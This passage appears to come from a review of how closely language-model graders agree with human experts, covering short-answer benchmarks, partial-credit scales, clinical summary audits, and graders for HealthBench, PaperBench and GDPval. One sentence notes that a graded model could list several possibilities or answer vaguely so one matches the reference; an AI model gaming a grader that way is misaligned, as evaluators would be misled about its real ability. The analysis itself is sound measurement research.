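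Arawjo also insists on keeping the labels used to build the grader separate from those used to correct its scores. If someone looks at a few disagreements, rewrites the grader's prompt and then measures its errors on the same answers, they will find fewer errors than the grader makes on other answers, so the correction will be too small even though the formula is right.

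## Agreement studies on short answers

Short answers should be the easiest to grade, because a name, a number or a couple of sentences leaves little to interpret when the grader has a reference. When recent language models mark short answers as right or wrong, they often agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Agreement falls when graders can give partial credit. Even when agreement is very high, the overall score of the system being graded can be several points off.

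### Right-or-wrong marks

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. They removed the options and had four models answer in their own words. Two of the researchers independently marked 800 MMLU-Pro answers and 792 GPQA-Diamond answers against the original correct options. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer.

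Many of these questions are unclear without their answer options, or have several right answers. The analysis therefore kept only the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators considered specific enough and thought had a single correct answer. It measured agreement with Scott's pi, which differs from kappa only in calculating chance agreement from the two markers' average acceptance rate.

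Small Qwen3 models with the reference came close to the agreement between the two humans, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models fell within the range of that agreement. Graders without the reference did clearly worse, and over 80% of the errors made by the two strongest of them were wrong answers they accepted. In a parallel test on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a pi of 0.97 with the reference. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, reached 0.98 with the reference but only 0.72 without it. A grader with the reference only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

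A newer check gives similar results. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), two annotators marked 400 answers to maths, reading and factual questions without seeing the verdicts of the grader, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Two other studies from 2026 found lower agreement. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, which concerns a benchmark for chat assistants' memory, two people reviewed 125 items. In *BLUEX v2*, which uses open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers decided whether answers met each criterion of a rubric.

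| Study | Marks compared | Human–human kappa | Grader–human kappa, for each human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues, all answers | 400 | 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.93 |
| HotpotQA answers only | 80 | 0.85 | 0.97 and 0.82 |
| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, random sample | 96 to 98 | 0.79 | 0.81 and 0.75 |
| Same study, full packet | 116 to 120 | 0.63 | 0.66 and 0.71 |
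| *BLUEX v2* | 200 | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 |

Of the five datasets in the 400-answer check, the two human annotators agreed least on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous references. That may be right, but the grader matched the first annotator on 79 of the 80 answers, so the second annotator may have been stricter, more lenient or less careful. On another dataset, SimpleQA, the annotators agreed on all 80 answers and the grader differed from them on two, which look like grader errors.

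The kappas in that study are also higher than they would be in ordinary use. The grader had accepted half of the sampled answers and rejected the other half, whereas it normally accepts about 93% of answers on HotpotQA. If its disagreements with the second annotator are equally common among accepted and rejected answers, then on the normal mix percentage agreement would stay at 91%, but kappa would fall from 0.82 to about 0.55.

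The choice of answers also matters in the LongMemEval study. Its full packet added answers chosen non-randomly, including some whose grades could affect the study's conclusions. Agreement fell for every pair of markers, including the two humans. A random sample can therefore make grading look more reliable than it is on the answers that decide a result. The study's figures also exclude answers that a human did not give a definite mark.

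Graders can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, the grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, including some that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. These errors lowered the measured accuracy from 72% to 62%. The error rates imply a kappa of about 0.74 between the grader and the humans, compared with 0.88 between the two humans.

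*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports the highest figure. Its manual review found that Qwen3-32B had graded 198 of 199 answerable questions correctly, but the reviewers also read the grader's rationale, which could have swayed them in doubtful cases. The annotators in the 400-answer check marked blind, so their slightly lower figures are better evidence.

### The graders of short-answer benchmarks

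SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with one indisputable short answer each, has a grader that sorts replies into "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Its prompt has become a common starting point for later benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult questions from experts, also uses a language model to match answers with references. In the 2026 check, the grader agreed with both annotators 97.5% of the time on 80 SimpleQA answers, which suggests that telling correct answers from incorrect ones is not the main difficulty in grading short answers.

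Answers that hedge or decline are harder to grade. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA, found that the grader too often labelled wrong answers "not attempted" when given the original prompt. When choosing between "incorrect" and "not attempted", it agreed with human experts only 75.27% of the time. Adding three kinds of counter-example to the prompt raised this to 97.58%. The check covered the outputs of one model, so the grader might still mislabel answers from models that hedge differently. The distinction matters because these benchmarks are often used to measure how much a model guesses, and labelling wrong answers "not attempted" makes a guessing model look cautious.

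*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) looked for answers that confuse a grader, without using human labels. It graded each answer ten times at a high temperature, which makes the model's output more random, and examined the answers whose grades varied. Long replies that contained more than the question asked for were a particular concern, and the prompt was revised as a result. This is an easy way to find confusing answers, but it misses errors that the grader makes every time.

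Researchers can also check a grader by having a different model grade the same answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) adapted the SimpleQA prompt and found that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Most of the disagreements involved answers that Gemini labelled "partially" or "other", which the study excludes from its analysis. This supports its conclusion that the choice of model made little difference to its results, but it does not show that either grader was right. A benchmark that had to score partly correct answers could not exclude these disagreements.

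### Why partial credit lowers agreement

*Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) includes enough detail to show the effect of partial credit. Human annotators labelled 330 answers to questions about companies' climate reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the same answers, using a prompt that included the question and an analyst's reference answer.

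| Human label | Grader: incorrect | Grader: incomplete | Grader: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Incomplete | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| Correct | 18 | 36 | 120 |

The human's and the grader's labels match exactly on 227 answers, or 69% (kappa 0.51). Agreement rises to 84% (kappa 0.64) if "incomplete" counts as correct, and to 78% (kappa 0.57) if it counts as incorrect. Of the 103 disagreements, 81 involve an "incomplete" label and 22 are between correct and incorrect. Of the 63 answers the human labeled "incomplete", the grader gave only 24 the same label.

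How "incomplete" is counted also affects which grader looks best. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did as well as Claude when "incomplete" counted as correct, with 280 matches to Claude's 277. On exact labels, it had only 179 matches to Claude's 227. A claim that a grader "agrees with humans 84% of the time" should therefore include how "incomplete" was counted. The study doesn't report agreement between human graders, so it's unclear how often two people would have agreed on "incomplete".

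Markers disagree more often on finer scales partly because those scales have more boundaries between grades. Suppose two markers score every answer for quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and their scores always differ by 0.1. If the answers are spread evenly, a single pass mark will fall between the two scores for about 10% of them. With two boundaries, as in correct, incomplete and incorrect, the markers will disagree on about 20%. On a scale from 0 to 5, which has five boundaries, they will disagree on about 50%, although their scores are no further apart.

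Markers also have to decide what is essential, because the reference lists the required points but not how much each is worth. In the example of the unconscious patient, an answer might recommend the right injection and nothing by mouth but leave out the second glucose reading. One marker could call that incomplete, while another could call it wrong because without the reading nobody would know whether the treatment had worked.

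The grader for student questions in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* shows the same pattern on a scale from 0 to 5. It gave exactly the expert's mark on 55% of answers and came within one point on about 92%, with a linear weighted kappa of 0.655. The set of 100 answers deliberately included difficult cases, since half were long and padded and half were short but incomplete. But the researchers used the expert's marks on these same answers to refine the grader's prompt, so agreement on new answers is probably lower. No second expert marked the answers, so there is no rate of agreement between experts for comparison.

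People can disagree just as much over partial marks. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) compared 291 marks for individual criteria on 72 exam answers. Three pairs of qualified markers had quadratic weighted kappas of only 0.50 to 0.59. Two models without extra training reached 0.51 and 0.60 against the examiner, and the best fine-tuned system reached 0.73. Training on marked examples can teach a model one examiner's habits, and the other human markers had no such training, so the fine-tuned system's higher kappa does not show that it marks better than they do.

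Detailed marking examples seem to help. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) adapted a detective board game into a reasoning test. Five people independently marked sample answers from 0 to 3, with two or three example answers for every mark on every question. They gave the same mark 88.6% of the time, much more often than the arithmetic above would suggest for four levels. GPT-4.1, with prompts built from the same material, matched the human marks 85.2% to 87.4% of the time, depending on the prompt.

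These figures may be too high, because the experimenters wrote the sample answers, and their half-right answers may have been more clearly half right than those of real players. They also used the same answers to choose the best of five prompts, but the best and worst prompts differed by only about two points, so this can't have mattered much.

### Accurate averages, inaccurate marks

Evaluators often need only a system's average score, and errors on single answers may cancel out in an average. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. A certified grader marked 989 answers that 23 models gave to 43 essay questions from a mock version of the final Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam. GPT-4.1 marked the same answers using a rubric and a reference answer. The two gave identical marks to 70.4% of the answers. The human grader's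 average was 68.4 out of 100, and GPT-4.1's was 62.8.

The overall gap hides large differences between models:

| Model that wrote the answers | Human score | Grader score | Identical marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 31 of 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.9 | 67.8 | 35 of 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 75.2 | 30 of 43 |
| o4-mini | 79.9 | 83.2 | 33 of 43 |

For DeepSeek R1, the two averages are less than a point apart even though 12 of the 43 answers received different marks, because marks that were too high offset marks that were too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of identical marks of all 23 models, but its two averages are ten points apart because the few differences were mostly in the same direction. The rankings also differ, with the human putting Gemini 2.5 Pro first and o4-mini third, and the grader putting o4-mini first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth.

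Shetty and colleagues suggest that the grader was strict because its prompt told it to be strict and follow the marking details exactly, and because the reference answers were shorter than most of the models' essays. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the differences between models, since GPT-4.1 marked its own answers 14.1 points lower than the human did, the largest gap of all. The study had only one human grader, so it can't establish whether the human's marks or GPT-4.1's were closer to what a second professional would give.

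Even 97% agreement does not guarantee an accurate average score. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of questions about details in crowded images, had people check 1,800 grades from six runs of 300 questions each. In one run, the grader and the human audit agreed on 97% of answers and disagreed on nine. The audit lowered that run's score by three points, or nine answers, so the grader must have accepted all nine answers and the human rejected them. In another run, they agreed on 98% of answers and the score didn't change, so the six disagreements must have been three in each direction.

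Correlations across whole exams tend to look better than correlations across single answers. In *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), university lecturers marked language models' answers to ten computer science exams. The best model grader, GPT-4V, had a correlation of 0.948 with the lecturers on whole exams but only about 0.7 on single questions. Some grading errors cancel when an exam's question scores are added up. The models being graded also differed widely in ability, with average scores from 21.5% to 59.4%, so even a rough grader could put most of them in order. GPT-4V still swapped two models whose scores from the lecturers were nearly six points apart. GPT-4V is an old model, but using exam totals for systems of very different ability will inflate a newer grader's correlation too.

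Researchers pay too little attention to whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. Mankour and colleagues consider their grader's strictness desirable because it avoids inflated scores, while *BLUEX v2* describes its grader's leniency as preferable for ranking models. Either bias is harmful if its size varies between systems, as it did in the CFA comparison.

### Shared references and easy questions

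Many of the annotators who marked answers as right or wrong could not have done so without the reference. Chandak and colleagues say this was true of their own marking because the questions covered so many specialised subjects. Two authors without specialised legal expertise marked the answers in *Beyond Case Law*, which argues that the official answers and the legal documents made such expertise unnecessary. But their kappa of 0.88 shows only that they interpreted the same material similarly. If an official answer is wrong, the two annotators and the grader may all agree in rejecting a correct one.

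Someone who knows the subject, like the lecturers, the programming expert and the certified CFA grader, can notice such a mistake. Agreement with these experts on single answers was lower than in most of the right-or-wrong studies, but they also gave partial marks, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from their expertise.

Selecting questions also raises agreement. Chandak and colleagues first had a model discard MMLU-Pro questions that seemed to need their answer options, which cut the set from 12,000 to 5,500. Annotators then excluded 307 of the 800 questions sampled. Law, psychology and history lost more questions than subjects with numerical answers did. The near-human agreement therefore applies to questions with one clear answer. *KoSimpleQA* similarly dropped 338 of its initial 1,501 questions because annotators on different platforms disagreed.

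Graders can agree less with experts on harder questions. In a Korean bar-exam study that Nagl lists, the grader's correlation with attorneys' scores was about 0.8 overall and 0.7 on the hard questions. The attorneys' correlation with one another was 0.93, but that was measured on easy questions, so it is not a fair benchmark for the grader on hard ones.

The answers in these studies also did not come from systems trained to get high grades from the grader. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model could give a vague answer or list several possibilities so that one might match, but they did not test how often this would work.

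## Agreement studies on long professional texts

Experts marking a patient summary or a legal opinion have to weigh several qualities against each other. The evidence on how well language models do this looks contradictory. Two clinical studies report agreement close to that between physicians, while an audit from November 2026 concludes that language models are not a safe substitute for clinical experts as graders. Much of the conflict arises because the studies emphasise different statistics.

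### Two favourable clinical studies

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested graders on model-written summaries of patients' earlier visits. Their rubric, PDSQI-9, has nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and succinctness. Eight use a scale from 1 to 5, and the ninth records whether the language is stigmatising. Seven physicians had marked 200 summaries, and the researchers kept 40 of them for the final test. The grader received the patient's notes, the summary and the rubric, but no reference summary to compare it with.

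The best grader, o3-mini with five marked examples in its prompt, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost five cents, compared with about 600 seconds and an estimated $50 for a physician. However, the correlation was calculated between the median of seven grader runs and the median of the physicians' marks, while the 22 seconds is the time for one run. A single run is probably less accurate than the median of seven, though seven runs would still be cheap.

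The study used a version of the intraclass correlation that is meant for averaged marks and ignores constant shifts between markers. The equivalent for a single marker is about 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises shifts, was 0.677. o3-mini typically gave the physicians' mark or one point more. Ignoring shifts can also hide differences between graders. Without examples in their prompts, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8×22B had almost the same intraclass correlation, 0.730 and 0.733, but alpha was 0.574 for GPT-4o and 0.429 for Mixtral, whose marks were typically one point too high.

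The coefficient of 0.818 also appears to pool all the attributes, because its confidence interval (0.772 to 0.854) is about as narrow as one would expect from 300 pairs of marks, and there were only 40 summaries. Pooling can raise agreement even if the grader can't tell a good summary from a bad one. If everyone gives high marks for comprehensibility and low marks for synthesis, the pooled marks will correlate.

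Croxford and colleagues also replaced each physician in turn with the grader and found no significant change in the panel's reliability. This is a weak test, because one of seven panel members has little influence on the overall reliability. In a second task, the graders did have a written reference, which was a list of diagnoses from expert annotators. o3-mini reached 0.710 on those 31 summaries, but the two tasks differ too much to say whether the reference helped.

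*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower grading decision. An AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic had answered questions from 112 patients about their operations. Two physicians independently sorted each of the 1,285 exchanges into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. They resolved disagreements by discussion, consulting a third physician if necessary. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked from approved clinical guidance and a decision tree based on the physicians' rules, but had no reference answers. It chose the same category as the physicians for 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. The researchers had refined its prompt on 132 simulated questions and did not change it for the test.

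The grader rejected 50 of the 928 responses that the physicians considered correct and accepted 35 of the 357 that they considered incorrect. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the assistant's accuracy was 71.1% by the grader's count and 72.2% by the physicians'. Half of the 50 correct responses it rejected were marked as incomplete or not specific enough. The 35 wrongly accepted responses, 9.8% of all the incorrect ones, matter more for safety. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model for the assistant and the grader may have affected the results.

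### The German audit

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on four sets of German texts from one university hospital.

| Texts | Experts | What the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | 3 or 4 clinicians | A mark on each of seven criteria adapted from PDSQI-9 |
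| 97 summaries of nursing records | At least 4 raters | A mark on each of ten adapted criteria |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model | 4 clinicians | Which is better on each of five criteria |
| 710 sections of letters that explain cancer-treatment recommendations to patients | 2 oncologists | Whether the section contains an error |

The six graders were open-weight models with 24 to 235 billion parameters. Pakull and colleagues chose such models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. They tried a plain prompt, one with detailed rules and one with marked examples, and also a vote among three of the graders. Each grader marked everything three times.

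Results varied widely by criterion. On the report summaries, the human benchmark was an average gap of 0.53 points from the experts' median, and every grader's average gap was larger. The gaps were largest for succinctness, at 1.05 to 1.40 points, although a few graders matched the human benchmark on clinical utility, usefulness and organisation. On the nursing summaries, most graders did about as well as the human benchmark of 0.82 points, and every grader beat the benchmark for succinctness. A good result for one criterion therefore may not carry over to another kind of document, even at the same hospital.

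In the patient letters, graders found between 13% and 90% of the sections in which an oncologist had flagged a major or critical error. MedGemma, the only grader with extra medical training, found the fewest. Reasoning did not reliably help either. With the same prompt, one Qwen3 model found 90% of these sections and its reasoning version found 62%. However, the grader that found 90% also raised many false alarms and had the lowest overall agreement in this task, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.52.

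Graders did worst when comparing discharge summaries. Their AC1 across all five criteria was 0.20 to 0.50, while the experts reached 0.78 with one another. The graders' coefficients ranged from −0.06 to 0.39 on which summary was more complete. The experts also agreed less on that question, with a coefficient of 0.51.

### Order effects and preference for model-written text

Pakull and colleagues showed the graders each pair of discharge summaries in both orders. The graders reversed 17% to 34% of their verdicts when the order changed, and they tended to favour the text that came first. The experts usually preferred the human text. MedGemma agreed with them on 54% of comparisons when that text came first and on 30% when it came second. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, agreed with them on 50% when it came first and 48% when it came second.

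The audit also concludes that every grader preferred model-written text, based partly on the direction of the reversals. After the swap, 32% of MedGemma's verdicts moved to the model's text and only 2% moved to the human's. These reversals can't separate a preference for model-written text from the order effect, because a grader that picks the human text when it comes first and the model's text when that comes first has picked the first text both times.

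The overall counts are more informative. The next table gives them for gpt-oss-120b with marked examples in its prompt. They are out of 175 comparisons (35 pairs on five criteria) and correspond to the percentages the audit reports.

| | Human text better | Tie | Model text better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 148 | 14 | 13 |
| Grader | 116 | 0 | 59 |

The model's share rose from 7% to 34%. Favouritism could explain this, but so could unreliable grading. Experts preferred the human text in 148 of 175 comparisons, so almost any grading error would help the model.

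The totals suggest that the grader was more likely unreliable than biased towards models. Its verdict differed from the experts' in 73 comparisons. The figures add up only if those include the 14 ties, which leaves 59 reversals of a clear verdict. Given its totals, the grader must have overturned 46 to 52 of the 148 verdicts for the human text, or about a third, and at least 7 of the 13 verdicts for the model's text. It therefore overturned a larger share of the verdicts for the model than of those for the human. Thirteen verdicts are too few to settle the matter, however, and the other graders may behave differently.

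### What changed when a grader replaced the panel

Pakull and colleagues then asked which decisions would have changed if a hospital had used a grader instead of its experts. For each type of task, they picked a grader that had agreed relatively well with the panel.

| Decision | Share changed or missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on a scale | 57.2% | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Winner of a comparison | 41.7% | 26.9% to 58.4% |
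| Section with a major or critical error | 10.2% missed | 5% to 18% |

The 57.2% counts every change of mark, even from 4 to 5. Individual experts also differ from their panel, and the human benchmarks of 0.53 and 0.82 points suggest they often do. The case study compares only the grader with the panel, so it's unclear how much lower, if at all, a single clinician's rate would have been.

The direction of the changes is a bigger problem than their number. The grader overrated the succinctness of the report summaries by 1.31 points on average and their accuracy by 0.66 points. It underrated the thoroughness of the nursing summaries by 1.05 points. A hospital that relied on these grades would think its summaries more succinct and accurate than its clinicians do, and might ask for detail the clinicians don't want.

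The 41.7% includes the changed ties, so the grader reversed a clear verdict in 34% of all comparisons. The 10.2% is almost the same as the 9.8% of incorrect responses that the grader accepted in the favourable Mayo Clinic study. However, the two rates refer to different kinds of error, and the German grader raised many more false alarms. Still, the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both recommend using graders to screen texts for human review and advise against replacing clinicians with them.

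### Why disagreement was largest where experts agreed most

Pakull and colleagues found that, for marks on a scale, graders differed most from the experts on the items where the experts were unanimous. This partly reflects how the audit measured the difference, so it is not clear evidence that graders fail on the easiest cases.

The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the distribution of the grader's marks for an item with the distribution of the experts' marks. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no mark in common. Suppose a grader gives an item 5 on every run. If every expert gave it 4, the divergence is 1. If half the experts gave it 4 and the other half 5, the divergence is only 0.31, because some experts gave the same mark as the grader. A grader that always marks one point too high will therefore look worst on items where the experts are unanimous, although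 its error is no larger there.

The results differed on other measures. The average gap between the grader's mark and the experts' median shrank slightly as the experts agreed more. In the comparisons of discharge summaries, accuracy rose sharply from items with low agreement to those with medium agreement, then levelled off. Graders rarely declared a tie, so they did badly when the experts were split between the two texts.

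The finding still has practical value. When experts are split, a grader with a consistent bias may happen to give one of several defensible marks, but when they are unanimous, the same bias produces a mark that none of them would accept. Pakull and colleagues point out that clinicians would most readily defer to the grader in these unanimous cases.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

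The choice of statistic is probably the main reason the studies' results differ. Both studies of summaries report Gwet's AC2, an agreement coefficient for ordered marks. Croxford and colleagues' best grader reached 0.826. The German audit's graders reached 0.62 to 0.87 on the report summaries and 0.69 to 0.86 on the nursing summaries, so the best of them did just as well by this measure.

The coefficient can be that high even when more than half the marks are changed, because the audit used quadratic weights, which count a one-point gap on a five-point scale as 94% agreement. The favourable study would probably also have looked worse if judged by a count of changed marks, since o3-mini often gave one point more than the physicians.

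Pooling the criteria hides further differences, in English as well as German. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical graders, describes a test of five open-weight models on 1,080 English answers to patients' questions. Three experts had labelled each answer. On average, the models matched the experts' label 98% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, 68% on missing content and 49% on empathy. The 98% may overstate the graders' ability, since serious problems were rare in these answers. An average over the criteria would give little indication of whether a grader could notice an omission, which is often what matters most in a clinical text.

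Task format is another plausible cause. The Mayo Clinic grader was given the relevant guidance and chose among four defined categories. Genovese and colleagues also describe VeriFact, which checks statements in a hospital summary against the patient's record. It matched the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences. Neither task requires the grader to decide how succinct a summary should be or which of two good summaries is better. In the German audit, the same graders came close to the human benchmark on the nursing summaries but fell far short of it on the paired discharge summaries. However, Pakull and colleagues did not test the same texts in two formats, so the texts could explain some of the difference.

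Model strength clearly matters among weak graders. In Croxford and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.332 without extra training, while o3-mini reached 0.803 without examples. But the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.762, and o3-mini dates from January 2025, so the favourable result did not require a model that is strong by today's standards. The German audit excluded commercial models, so it can't show how well the best current ones would do.

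There is less evidence about language, because none of these studies gave the same graders the same texts in German and English. The good results on the nursing summaries show that German text doesn't by itself make a grader fail. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which the best grader matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, and performance varied by language. Language may therefore have contributed to the German results, but it can't explain why they differ so much from one criterion to the next.

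### A grader that tracked the experts' average

The clinical experts in the audit mostly agreed with one another, but experts in German tax law did not. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 115 university exam questions with written solutions. They split each solution into separate legal statements with point values, and the grader awards full or partial credit for each.

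To check this method, three evaluators with a background in tax law independently marked 20 statements. All three gave the same mark to only three statements, and their intraclass correlation was 0.367. The grader's marks still correlated closely with the experts' average. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of items two markers put in the same order, was 0.718 on 59 evaluations.

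These results do not show that the grader agrees with experts better than the experts agree with one another. The grader was compared with the experts' average, which is easier to match than one person's marks. Consistent differences in strictness also lower this version of the intraclass correlation but do not affect Kendall's tau. The sample of 20 statements is too small to measure the experts' agreement precisely.

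A fairer test would compare each expert with the other two. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this with three chief physicians, and a fourth settles the cases where the other two disagree. Its standard for the grader is fairly lenient, though. One way the grader can pass is if its confidence interval includes the physicians' average score, which is easier with a smaller sample because the interval is wider.

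Wind and colleagues use their result only to justify comparing systems, not to predict an examiner's decision. That seems right, because a high rank correlation is useful for ordering answers but doesn't show that the grader awards the right number of points or would pass the right candidates. Relying on one expert is also risky. Two of the study's evaluators agreed moderately with each other, but the third agreed only weakly with either of them, so the same grader could look good or bad depending on who supplied the labels.

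### The graders of HealthBench, PaperBench and GDPval

Many developers compare their models on benchmarks that depend on a grader, so grader errors affect many published scores. OpenAI built three of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, HealthBench, PaperBench and GDPval, and checked each one's grader in a different way.

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), and GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets it. To check the grader, OpenAI compared its decisions with 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 responses. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's search results, repeated the check on 3,000 of these cases and found almost the same level of agreement.

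*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. The researchers wrote its 20 rubrics with the papers' own authors, and these contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. The grader receives the original paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files of the attempt. The researchers compared the grader's marks with their own for partial replications of five papers. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research plans, later ran a similar check on 30 plans. Two annotators marked every plan, and a third settled their disagreements.

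*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work such as reports, spreadsheets and designs from 44 occupations. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, taking over an hour for each comparison. A grader based on GPT-5 made the same comparisons. *MKA* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional tasks, uses GDPval's agreement measure, but its grader checks separate criteria instead of choosing a winner.

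The table also includes *PRBench* (2025), for which experts wrote rubrics for high-stakes professional questions, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which uses business cases with instructors' solutions.

| Benchmark | What the grader has | Grader with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Rubric | Macro-F1 0.71 | About the same |
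| *PRBench* | Rubric | Kappa 0.60 | Kappa 0.59 |
| PaperBench | Rubric and original paper | F1 0.83 | Not reported |
| *Idea2Plan* | Rubric | F1 0.94 (best grader) | Kappa 0.77 |
| GDPval | A human expert's work, as the rival answer | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | Rubric of objective checks | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Business cases | Written solution and a rubric | Rank correlation 0.54 | Close to the grader's |

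The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* states that HealthBench's grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another.

#### What the HealthBench figure means

Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for criteria the experts consider met and one for criteria they consider not met. Each score is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts the cases that both the grader and the expert put in that category, *FP* those that only the grader put there, and *FN* those that only the expert did. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus one. HealthBench's 0.71 would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.42, near the bottom of the "moderate" band. Physicians may do no better on these questions, but a large share of the individual marks is still open to dispute.

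The check also covers only the 34 general criteria that many conversations share. Most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation, including 85% of those in the study of Google's answers. The *MeditronFO* project found that graders can differ in opposite directions on the two kinds of criteria, so accuracy on the general ones is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest. Three or more physicians write and revise each rubric in the newer *HealthBench Professional*, which should make the criteria clearer, but the grader still needs to be checked.

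*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, reports a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 for pass-or-fail criteria and presents this as better than HealthBench's 0.71. The two benchmarks use different criteria and experts, so the comparison is weak evidence of which grader is better. In *ResearchRubrics*, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when graders could award partial credit, much as it does on short answers.

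#### The limits of the PaperBench check

PaperBench's grader used o3-mini, which had an F1 score of 0.83 and cost about $66 per attempt graded. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade an attempt. A stronger model, o1, scored 0.84 and cost $830. Starace and colleagues state that their grader is less accurate than an expert.

Five papers are a small sample, even with hundreds of requirements in each rubric. The researchers also made the test replications themselves, either from scratch or by modifying the original authors' code. An agent's replications may fail in different ways from these, for example by including code that looks complete but never runs the experiment. *Idea2Plan* found that every grader it tested was too lenient, which is a reason to look for the same bias in PaperBench.

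#### Why GDPval's five-point gap is larger than it looks

Patwardhan and colleagues describe their grader's 66% agreement with human experts as only five points below the 71% between experts. GDPval scores each verdict as 0, 0.5 (a tie) or 1 and defines agreement as one minus the gap between two verdicts, so a coin toss would reach 50%. The experts are about 21 points above that and the grader about 16, so the grader achieves roughly three quarters of the agreement beyond chance that a second expert would.

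The average also hides variation in agreement between the systems being graded. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, and lower for capable OpenAI models. The difficulty of judging strong work doesn't fully explain this, because the experts rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 highest overall. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that the grader favours answers like its own. The agreement figure also excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably, for example because they required internet access or software it couldn't run. The researchers still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

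*MKA* reports much higher agreement, 96.2%, but its criteria are objective checks, such as whether a calculated value is within a stated tolerance. Human experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of them, so the grader disagreed with an expert far more often than a second expert would have (3.8% of criteria versus 0.2%). The grader wrongly rejected some answers because it matched wording or structure too strictly, while the experts accepted them as equivalent.

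#### When a written solution is available

Of the benchmarks in the table, only the business cases have a solution written for the model to compare answers with. Even so, the model's marks had a rank correlation of just 0.54 with the human graders' marks. The human graders wrote their own rubrics from the same solutions, and their marks also differed considerably from one another.

After marking the answers themselves, the experts in that study reviewed the automated marks and considered 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. Approval is easier to get than independent agreement, because an expert who would have given an answer 6 points may see nothing wrong with a 7. A developer who validates a grader by asking experts to approve its marks will therefore get a much higher figure than one who compares its marks with the experts' own.

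## Experiments that change or remove the reference

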